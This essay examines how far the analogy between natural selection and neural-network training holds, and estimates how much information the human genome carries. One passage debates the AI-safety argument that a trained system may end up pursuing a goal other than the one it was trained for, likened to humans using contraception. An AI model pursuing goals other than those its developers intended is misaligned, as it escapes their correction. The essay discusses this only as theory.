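# Biological evolution and machine-learning training: how far the analogy holds, and how much information the genome carries

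## Natural selection, brain development and neural-network training in outline

Biological evolution is the change in living populations over many generations. Machine learning is a way of building computer programs that improve by adjusting themselves to data. AI researchers often compare the two because natural selection produced the human brain without an engineer, and engineers now produce capable AI systems through long runs of small automatic corrections. These researchers agree that the comparison is useful but disagree about which part of AI development is like evolution. The disagreement is easy to miss because they use the same words to mean different things.

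### Natural selection and the genome

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they help their bearers survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858. The biologist Richard Lewontin later summarized Darwin's argument as three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ in body and behaviour (variation), the differences affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction), and offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance). Philosophers have since found unusual cases that these principles miss, but the principles work well as a first description.

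Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and so raises more pups, many of them also long-legged. Suppose one wolf in ten has long legs, long-legged wolves leave, on average, 1.5 times as many surviving pups as other wolves, and pups always inherit their parents' leg length. The long-legged share rises from 10% to about 14% in one generation, to 20% in two, and to above 85% in ten. Nothing in this process intends the result or looks ahead, so phrases such as "evolution designed" are shorthand for a very long series of such shifts.

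Offspring inherit mainly a genome, which Genetics Home Reference's *Genome* defines as the entire set of genetic instructions in a cell. In humans it consists of 23 pairs of chromosomes plus one small chromosome in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments. Chromosomes contain DNA, a molecule shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a pair of chemical units called bases, and the four kinds of base are written A, C, G and T. *Base Pair*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), explains that A always pairs with T and C with G. One side of the ladder therefore determines the other, so a single string of letters describes the whole molecule. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. New variation arises when cells copy this string imperfectly, and sexual reproduction reshuffles existing variation.

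The information such a string can hold is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If all four DNA letters are equally likely, the question "Is it A or C?" halves the options and a second yes-or-no question identifies the letter, so each letter carries 2 bits. Three letters can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different strings and carry 6 bits. In general, picking one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits.

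### From genome to brain

A fertilised egg contains a genome but no brain. Nearly every cell that descends from the egg carries the same genome, and cells come to differ because they use different parts of it. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a particular protein or RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Some of these proteins attach to DNA near other genes and make those genes more or less active, and the products of those genes affect others in turn. Signals from neighbouring cells and from the egg's contents affect this network of genes differently in different parts of the embryo, so one cell becomes a skin cell and another becomes a neuron, the type of cell that carries signals in the brain.

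In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) find most of the usual metaphors for the genome inadequate. Unlike a blueprint, the genome has no parts that match the parts of the finished structure. Blueprints also omit how to build the thing and leave little room for variation, whereas genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still turn out somewhat different. A recipe comes closer, because the cook sets up the ingredients and the oven, and the chemistry that follows doesn't need to be written down. By Mitchell and Cheney's account, a DNA sequence directly encodes only which molecules bind to which, and how readily, and everything else follows from those affinities as the embryo grows. They prefer a comparison from machine learning, in which the genome is a compressed description that development unpacks into a new animal of the right kind.

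The genome also specifies the brain's wiring indirectly. Neurons connect at synapses, whose strength determines how much one cell's activity affects the next. In a very small nervous system, a genome could in principle specify every synapse. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, about 7,000 synapses and much the same wiring in every individual of an inbred strain. Mammals have far too many connections for that, so their genomes must supply rules instead. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. The same rule can wire a hundred cells or a million, although Zador concedes that the resulting brain would not be very interesting.

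Real developmental rules work through chemistry and position. *Constructive connectomics* (2022), a paper on how growing nerve fibres find their targets, proposes one mechanism. As cells divide, related cells end up with related patterns of gene activity, and these patterns form gradients across the tissue. A nerve fibre can follow the gradients to a distant part of the brain, so growth produces the layout without a stored list of destinations.

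Such wiring can support elaborate behaviour before an animal has had much chance to learn. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, mention spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth. Zador adds the example of deer mice. Related species dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the way their biological parents did. Lifetime learning, which is what a brain learns from experience during the animal's own life, then builds on what the animal inherits. Young rats have an innate tendency to form a map of space, which appears the first time they explore outside the nest, but the places on the map depend on where they go.

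### How engineers train a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, loosely like the strength of a synapse. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. If each of N units connects to every unit, there are N² weights, so a thousand units have a million weights. The plan of units and connections is called the architecture.

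At the start the weights are mostly random and the outputs are useless. Training changes the weights with the help of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The standard method is gradient descent. The computer works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

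The learning rate sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w that multiplies its input, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the loss (here the squared error) is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings the loss to about 2.1. Training a large model adjusts billions or trillions of weights at once in the same way, over a great many examples.

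Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training for a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives 0. No one has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

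In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the network acts and a reward function scores the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the common procedure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model receives a problem and may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every step. A good score makes the whole sequence of steps more likely next time, including any that did not help. In this simple form, the model learns nothing from an attempt until it ends.

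Both methods change the weights, but in-context learning does not. A trained model given a few invented words with their translations, followed by a new sentence, may translate the sentence correctly with its weights unchanged. The adaptation exists only in the network's temporary activity while it processes that input, and it does not carry over to a new conversation. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) distinguishes in-context learning from "in-weight" learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compared what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and what is in the context to working memory.

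### Loops inside loops

Zador observes that machine-learning researchers use "learning" for any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters, while biologists reserve it for changes that come from an individual's experience. Biologists therefore count much of what an animal's brain can do as unlearned, even though natural selection drew on the lives of many ancestors to produce it. Zador proposes treating evolution and individual learning as nested loops, in which the outer loop changes the learner, or how it learns, and the inner loop is the learning that follows.

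An animal's inner loop is its lifetime. Experience changes its synapses from day to day, and those changes are lost when it dies. The outer loop runs across generations. Animals that learned or behaved well enough leave more offspring, whose genomes differ slightly from their parents'. Each offspring then begins its own inner loop with a new brain.

For an engineer, the inner loop is a training run. Suppose she trains a small network with a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss jumps about without settling. She throws the weights away, sets the rate to 0.01 and starts again. Changing the rate is one step of the outer loop. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* gives the general form. Within a run, a learning rule moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁ to θ₂ and so on. Between runs, a person or an automatic search changes the starting weights θ₀, the learning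 rule or the architecture to try to improve the next run. The outer loop is far slower than the inner one because each outer step normally has to wait for a whole run to finish.

Gradient descent is the inner loop here, but it can also be the outer one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, opens *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. He calls the finished player the inner algorithm and gradient descent the outer algorithm that edits it. If the trained model can learn from its context, as language models can, gradient descent becomes an outer loop with in-context learning inside it. The rival comparisons differ mainly in whether evolution is set beside gradient descent or one level further out.

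### Four rival mappings

| Evolution as… | What does evolution's work in AI | What corresponds to the genome | What corresponds to lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradient descent on a huge body of text | The weights at the end of pretraining | In-context learning, with the weights fixed |
| Architecture search | A search over wiring plans and settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate | The chosen architecture and settings | The training run that sets the weights |
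| Author of the training code | Engineers who write and revise the code | The code for the learning algorithm and everything needed to run it | The training run that this code carries out |
| Designer of reward functions | Whoever devises the losses and rewards | Mostly the code for the rewards, plus a short description of a learning algorithm | Training of the weights under those rewards |

Buckman compares pretraining to evolution most plainly in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, saying that pretraining compresses human text into parameters as evolution compressed ancestral experience into DNA. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* also compares DNA to the weights. Karpathy has called pretraining "crappy evolution", while Sutskever doubts that pretraining has any human counterpart.

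The other three mappings all compare the training of weights to learning within a lifetime, and they overlap. Architecture search in the narrow sense adjusts a limited set of options within an algorithm that people wrote. Byrnes's "genome = code" comparison covers the whole algorithm, matching evolution to the engineers and an adult's thinking to the trained program. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, emphasizes one part of that code in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). He suspects that evolution built much of its complexity into the signals that direct what different parts of the brain learn, and when. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, combines two of the mappings in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), where evolution supplies both the settings and the loss functions.

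Whether pretraining is compared to evolution or to childhood affects what one expects AI to need. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If pretraining stands in for evolution, much of that gap may exist because models have to learn what people inherit, and more data and computation of the same kind could be enough. If it stands in for childhood, the gap suggests that current methods lack some idea about how to learn, or what to reward, that would let models learn with far less data and computation.

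## In what sense natural selection is a learning algorithm

Evolution and training both change something step by step according to how well it performs. Under certain conditions, the equations for natural selection are identical to those of known learning methods. How far this supports the comparison depends on those conditions and on what the equations leave out.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

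The simplest model of selection tracks several types of organism, each of which produces offspring of its own type. Let pᵢ be type i's share of the population and fᵢ its fitness, here the average number of surviving offspring per individual. The replicator equation gives the type's share in the next generation:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ fᵢ / f̄

where f̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitness 1, 1 and 2. Mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the new shares are 0.417, 0.25 and 0.333. The first two types are as numerous as before, but they are now a smaller part of a larger population.

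Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs after new evidence, has the same form:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

P(Hᵢ) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | Hᵢ), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose half the coins in a drawer are ordinary pennies, 30% are ordinary dimes and 20% have two heads. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it and gets heads. The likelihoods are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, in the same ratio as the fitnesses above, and the probabilities that the coin is a penny, a dime or two-headed become 0.417, 0.25 and 0.333. If the same coin lands heads again, the probability that it is two-headed rises to 0.5, as a second generation of selection would raise the third type to half the population.

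Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) independently pointed out this match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation. Both treat Bayes' rule as a special case, because an organism's fitness often depends on its neighbours, whereas the chance that a two-headed coin lands heads doesn't depend on the other coins in the drawer. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) goes further and proposes defining fitness as a likelihood. A type's fitness would then be a statistical model of a particular environment, which would avoid the old complaint that "the fittest survive" is circular.

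Iacovacci (2026) stresses in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the match between the replicator equation and Bayes' rule holds only for pure selection in an infinite population. In a finite population, chance also changes each type's share (genetic drift), and a useful type can die out before it spreads. Mutation is a bigger problem. The replicator equation only reweights types that already exist, just as Bayes' rule only reweights hypotheses already on the list, so adding mutation breaks the match. Iacovacci suggests treating each mutation as a small experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring is the treated case. He develops this only for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, but it covers where new candidates come from, which the Bayesian picture omits.

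### When selection climbs a slope

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, describes the change in the average of any trait z:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is relative fitness, an individual's fitness divided by the mean. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. *Price's equation made clear* calls the two terms selection and transmission.

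The trait can be fitness. Iacovacci shows that if each type's fitness stays constant, mean fitness changes by its variance divided by its mean, plus a term for mutation. In the three-type example the variance is 0.16, so selection raises mean fitness by 0.16 / 1.2 = 0.133, from 1.2 to 1.333. A variance can't be negative, so the selection term never lowers mean fitness. But if one in ten offspring of the third type mutates into the first type, the mutation term is −0.033 and mean fitness rises only to 1.3. Enough harmful mutation would cancel the gain.

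A version for several traits, the Lande equation, looks much more like gradient descent. For a single trait, the average changes by the trait's variance times the slope of relative fitness. Suppose leg length in wolves has a variance of 4 cm² and each extra centimetre raises relative fitness by 0.05. If pups inherit leg length exactly, the average rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 cm in a generation. The variance acts as the learning rate, so if leg length doesn't vary, the average won't change, however steep the slope. Selection on one trait also shifts traits that vary with it. If leg length and paw width have a covariance of 2 cm², the same selection on legs widens paws by 0.1 cm, even if paw width has no effect on survival.

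Selection climbs a fitness slope when heritable variation lies along that slope, the slope stays the same from one generation to the next, and mutation does not undo the gain.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts selection and most training methods into one formula:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

θ stands for the traits or weights. The force f is usually a slope of performance, and the metric M rescales movement in different directions. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

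| Method | Force | Metric | Bias or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness across a population | How traits vary and covary | Mutation, drift |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Average slope over a batch of data | The same in every direction | Noise from the choice of batch |
| Newton's method | Slope at one point | Inverse of the curvature there | None |
| Adam, a popular training method | Slope at successive points | A separate scale for each weight | Momentum |

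Frank explicitly presents this formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. He derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, so it would also fit processes that nobody calls learning. The fact that selection fits it is therefore weak evidence that selection resembles training. It is more informative to compare what each term represents in the two processes. In selection, the metric comes from whatever variation the population happens to have, while in training an engineer chooses or computes it.

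### Genes as players, and what selection can learn

Sexual reproduction complicates the comparison with learning, because it breaks up successful combinations of genes in every generation. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) connects selection in sexual populations to a learning method called multiplicative weights, which is typically used to combine advice from several weighted forecasters. After each round, the method multiplies each forecaster's weight by 1 + ηℓ, where ℓ is that forecaster's payoff and η sets the step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, payoffs 1, 1 and 2, and η = 0.1, the new weights are 0.491, 0.295 and 0.214. *Making the most of potential* notes that the rule turns into the replicator equation as η grows.

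In *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) treat each gene as a player in a repeated game. The gene's variants, called alleles, are the available moves, and their frequencies are the weights. All the players receive the same payoff, which is the fitness of the organism they build together. In the limit of weak selection, where all genotypes have nearly equal fitness, the standard equations of population genetics are the multiplicative-weights equations for this game. An allele gains according to its mixability, which is its average fitness across the partners it occurs with. Suppose allele A gives fitness 1.02 with any partner, while B gives 1.05 with a partner found in 20% of the population and 1.00 with everyone else. B is part of the best combination, but its average is only 1.01, so A gains on it. *Game changing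 mutation* points out that Chastain and colleagues do not show that the process settles down or that fitness keeps rising.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a model of how complicated a thing selection can produce in a reasonable time. In the model, an organism is a function from circumstances to responses, and there is assumed to be an ideal function that gives the best response in every circumstance. Performance is the average agreement with the ideal, from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always right). Mutation produces slightly different functions, and selection keeps those that perform measurably better, or at least no worse. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without needing an unrealistic number of generations or individuals.

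Suppose the best response to three chemical signals is to make a protein only when all three are present, and each of the eight combinations is equally common. An organism's score is the fraction of the time it responds correctly minus the fraction it responds incorrectly. An organism that always makes the protein scores −0.75. One that requires one of the signals scores 0.25, one that requires two scores 0.75, and one that requires all three scores 1, so each mutation in the right direction raises the score. Now suppose the best response depends on whether an odd or even number of certain signals is present (a parity function). An organism that responds to even a slightly wrong set of signals is correct exactly half the time and scores 0, so selection has no improvement to favor until a mutation produces exactly the right set.

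Valiant proved that rules requiring every condition in a set to be present are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common, and that parity functions are not. A learner that can examine individual labelled examples can learn parity by writing each example as an equation and solving for the set of conditions that matter. Selection works only from overall performance. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the general result that the evolvable functions are exactly those a learner can find using only the correlation between its guesses and the right answers. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) adds that, for a fixed mix of circumstances, performance need never fall during evolution. These theorems describe an idealised process in which the ideal function doesn't change, and *Simulating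 Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports that few researchers have checked them even in simulation. Still, they place selection within the theory of machine learning as a real but restricted kind of learner.

### How random mutations can replace a computed gradient

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss for every weight. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, estimate those slopes by trial. The program makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

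new weights = old weights + α × (1 / Nσ) × Σ (score × random change)

N is the number of copies, σ the size of the changes and α the learning rate.

Suppose a network has two weights, and raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the score while raising the second by one unit adds 1. We test four copies, one for each combination of moving the weights up or down by 0.1. The score changes by +0.4 if both go up, +0.2 if the first goes up and the second down, −0.2 if the first goes down and the second up, and −0.4 if both go down. For each weight, we multiply each score change by +1 if that weight went up or −1 if it went down, average the four results, and divide by 0.1. This gives 3 for the first weight and 1 for the second, which is the exact gradient, found without calculus from total scores alone.

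With many weights the estimate becomes very noisy, because every score mixes the effects of all the changes. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that if a layer has d weights and the program tests N random directions, each forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is (d + 1) / N times the squared length of the true gradient. A layer in an 8-billion-parameter language model can have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million. With 30 directions, the error for such a layer is typically about 750 times as long as the true gradient.

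Evolution strategies are only loosely evolutionary, since no copy survives to breed. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyse a procedure closer to mutation and selection, though with a single individual. The program randomly changes all the weights of one network. It keeps any change that lowers the loss, and the more a change raises the loss, the less likely the program is to keep it. They prove that for very small mutations this is gradient descent plus random noise, which averages out over many separate runs. If the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves on average in the direction of steepest descent, but the size of the average step no longer depends on the steepness. In simulations with shallow and deep networks, the correspondence also held for mutations of ordinary size.

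The steps point downhill only on average, so a single run takes a very roundabout path. In the strict version, the downhill part of a step is about 0.4 times the mutation size σ, however many weights there are. The noise is about 0.7σ in each weight, which comes to about 700σ in a network with a million weights.

### Language models trained by mutation

Noise this large suggests that evolution strategies should fail on large language models, as most researchers assumed until 2025. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). They changed all the weights at once, used only 30 mutated copies per step, and compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning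 methods that use gradients. All the methods had the same number of trial problems.

Evolution strategies did best on every model. They raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 10% to 60.5% with evolution strategies, and to 32.5% in the best gradient-based run.

Abdi and colleagues did not reproduce an advantage that large. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), they repeated the comparison on two smaller models and found the methods within 3 to 4 points of each other. They suspect that the results differ because each team implemented, tuned or evaluated GRPO differently. Even so, roughly equal performance is surprising given the arithmetic above.

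Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer an explanation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, with 200 examples per task and again 30 copies per step. When they trained on each task separately for 300 steps, evolution strategies slightly beat GRPO on all four. When they trained on the tasks in sequence, for 100 steps each, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, and in an almost unrelated direction.

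Hoy and colleagues argue that most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the task. In those directions the updates are a random walk, whose squared length should be α²dT / N after T steps. For 4 billion weights and their settings, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, which matches what they measured. Nearly all the movement was therefore noise that did no harm to the task, while the few directions that mattered received enough signal. Similarly, genetic drift accounts for most change in DNA sequences.

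The noise did some harm elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score of the model trained with evolution strategies fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO version's rose to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

All these experiments began with models already pretrained by gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also trained a small language model from random weights. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each mutation of a layer from two thin strips of random numbers instead of a full grid. A layer with 17 million weights needs about 8,000 random numbers per copy, and Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this method adds 0.1% to the error. Sarkar and colleagues varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population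 reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent. A population of 2 did far worse.

The two models had different architectures, and the gradient-trained one used a very basic form of gradient descent, so the comparison was not equal. The largest population also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Mutation and scoring can therefore pretrain a language model, but so far only a tiny one and with a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning looks more practical. With equal hardware and time, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

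### Whether fitness is an objective

In pretraining, engineers choose a loss, and the training text stays the same whatever the model does. Whether evolution has a comparable objective matters for a well-known argument in AI safety. The argument is that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another.

Critics of this argument say that evolution selects for particular traits, which keep changing, and does not optimise for fitness. Dark moths replaced light ones in England when soot blackened the trees, and light moths returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria produce both a toxin and its antidote. This helps them while they are rare, because the toxin kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin wastes energy and selection acts against producing it. On this account, fitness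 measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Someone who breeds only light moths is selecting for lightness, even though the genes for lightness then have the highest fitness by definition.

Selection can lower a population's mean fitness. Suppose trees always leave 0.5 more offspring than bushes, but every plant leaves fewer as trees spread and cast shade. If q is the share of trees, a bush has fitness 3 − 2.5q and a tree 3.5 − 2.5q. As trees take over, mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. At q = 0.5, the Price equation splits one generation's change in mean fitness into a gain of 0.03 from selection and a loss of 0.16 from the extra shade. *Host–parasite coevolution* uses the same split for parasites whose hosts evolve defences.

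Defenders of the comparison reply that a breeder's preference determines fitness, whereas birds spare dark moths only because light ones are easier to see. The favoured colour changes with the background, so they argue that survival and reproduction describe the target better than any colour does. They add that machine learning has moving targets too. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs train against each other, a Go tactic that beats weak opponents earns reward only until the opponents improve. The critics answer that the Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are rewarded first for making a toxin and then for not making it.

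That answer compares things at different levels, since the toxin corresponds to the tactic and reproduction corresponds to winning. The moving target therefore makes evolution very different from pretraining on a fixed body of text, but hardly different from programs that learn by playing each other. The remaining difference is that engineers write down what counts as winning and can change it, while nothing in nature specifies fitness apart from the reproduction that actually happens.

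The dispute matters mainly for the stronger version of the AI argument, in which a trained system will by default end up far from its intended goal. That version depends much more than the modest one on the claim that evolution had a single, consistent target and missed it. Both sides accept the modest version, in which traits that once served reproduction persist after circumstances change and may stop serving it.

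### Outcomes, populations and credit

Selection responds only to reproductive outcomes. An animal may make millions of decisions, and what affects the next generation is how many offspring it and its relatives leave. Pretraining provides a separate loss for every token, so a thousand-token text gives a thousand corrections. That is an enormous difference in the richness of feedback, but it is one of degree, because reinforcement learning that scores only a finished answer lies in between. (How many bits selection can gain per generation is a separate calculation, for a later section.)

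For asexual organisms, evolving as a population is mostly not a fundamental difference from gradient descent, which normally improves one model. Whitelam and colleagues derive gradient descent from mutation and selection with a single individual, and Frank shows that a population's average moves according to its slopes and covariances, regardless of other details of its makeup. Sex is different in kind because it can bring together useful mutations from different ancestors in one descendant, and selection then favours alleles that work well with many others. Engineers can merge separately trained models, but an ordinary training run has no equivalent step.

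Gradient descent and natural selection also differ in how they assign credit, meaning how much each weight or gene contributed to the result. Gradient descent on a neural network uses backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network and finds the slope for every weight with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. In selection and evolution strategies, the only evidence of each contribution is which variants did better. These methods can move in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but Kaya and Hashemi's formula shows that the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights. In that sense the difference is one of degree, though for a large model it is a factor of millions or billions, unless most directions don't matter, as in Hoy and colleagues' experiments.

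Backpropagation differs in kind from selection because it works only if the program can trace, through smooth mathematical steps, how each weight affects the loss. Selection needs only variants that differ in how well they do, so it can act on traits that don't vary smoothly, such as whether an animal has an extra type of neuron or which signals switch learning on. Sarkar and colleagues took advantage of this on a small scale when they trained a network made entirely of whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust in small steps.

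## How much information the human genome carries

Published figures for the information in the human genome run from about 4 megabytes (MB) to 3 gigabytes (GB). They differ mostly because "information" can mean several things: how much a DNA string as long as the genome could hold, how far a program can compress the genome, how much of it affects the organism, or how short a description of it could be. For the comparison with AI, the amount that affects the organism matters most, because selection can't preserve anything else.

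### Storage capacity and the "3 gigabytes" figure

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each, that is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. This is an upper limit on the information the genome carries. The figure depends only on the number of letters, so it would be the same for 3.1 billion letters picked at random or for the letter A written 3.1 billion times.

Discussions of AI often put the size of the human genome at 3 GB. Laud, Menghani and Keralapura (2020), in *Genome Compression Against a Reference*, give that size for a genome stored naively as a text file. Computers usually store each character in such a file as 8 bits, but DNA has only four letters, so 2 bits per letter are enough. Quoting 3 GB as the information in the genome therefore overstates its capacity fourfold.

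People carry two copies of nearly every chromosome, one from each parent. Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, counts both and gets 12.12 billion bits for a woman and 11.94 billion for a man, whose Y chromosome is shorter than the X. Both are about 1.5 GB. But any two people's DNA is about 99.6% identical, even counting insertions and deletions, and the two copies in one person are about as similar, so the second copy mostly repeats the first. A parent also passes on only one copy's worth of DNA to each child, so the single-copy figure of 775 MB is a better measure of the information available to evolution.

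### Compressed size

A DNA compressor reads the sequence from the beginning and predicts each letter from the ones before it. Storing a letter takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the compressor gave that letter, so better predictions make a smaller file. The pretraining loss of a language model uses the same formula.

*JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) describes a compressor that beat all earlier entries in a human-genome benchmark. Some of its component models predict the next letter from the last few. Others match the current stretch to an earlier occurrence and predict that it will continue the same way. At the strongest settings, a neural network combines the predictions. The program reduced a complete human genome to about 539 MB, or 1.4 bits per letter. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) had reported a figure of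 about 580 MB.

Compression saves only 30%, even though Dynomight estimates that 50 to 60% of human DNA consists of repeated sequences. This is probably because most of the repeats are old. Each has picked up its own mutations, which the compressor has to store individually, so a good deal of the 539 MB is taken up by random mutations. Random letters are the hardest to compress, and the compressor has to store unpredictable letters whether or not they have ever had a function.

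A person's genome takes far less data to send if sender and receiver already have a copy of the same human genome, because the sender then has to list only the differences. Laud and colleagues report that an existing tool, DNAZip, stores a person's genome this way in about 4 MB, and they reduce that by 11%.

Dynomight connects this result to Claude Shannon's definition of information, which applies the same formula to whole messages. The amount of information in a message depends on which other messages could have been sent. If the possible messages are all human genomes, a few megabytes is about right for one person's genome. But this measures how one person differs from another, so DNA that everyone shares adds almost nothing to the total. Dynomight points out that the most important DNA often varies the least. In a population of clones, each genome would carry zero bits by this measure,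 even though it would still contain the instructions for building a body.

### The part that affects the organism

A stretch of DNA carries functional information if changing it would alter the organism's fitness. Biologists have long argued about how much of the genome meets this definition, and the argument intensified sharply in 2012.

That year ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, assigned a function to 80% of it. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* puts the project at 1,640 data sets and 147 cell types. The researchers looked for biochemical activity by recording which stretches cells copied into RNA, where regulatory proteins attached, and which chemical marks appeared on the proteins that package DNA. A stretch counted as functional if at least one such event happened in at least one cell type. That 80% would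 hold 620 MB.

Dan Graur, a biologist at the University of Houston, was among the sharpest critics. His objection concerns the word "function". A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Graur wants DNA to count as functional only if it has an effect of the explanatory kind, one that selection has favoured. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, sorts DNA into four classes:

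- "literal" DNA, where the order of the letters matters
- "indifferent" DNA, where only the presence of the stretch matters
- "junk" DNA, which neither helps nor harms
- "garbage" DNA, which does slight harm but which selection has not yet removed

Cells can copy all four classes of DNA into RNA, so finding RNA copied from a stretch of DNA doesn't show which class that stretch belongs to. Graur also argues from the number of harmful mutations a population can survive, and the next section covers that calculation.

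*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) lists two facts that fit badly with the 80% figure. Between half and two-thirds of the human genome consists of dead transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves from place to place. The lungfish genome is 60 times the size of the human one, which is hard to explain if most DNA is necessary. ENCODE's later definition, in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, is narrower than its 2012 test because it requires a molecular product or a biochemical activity with a "mechanistic" role in regulation.

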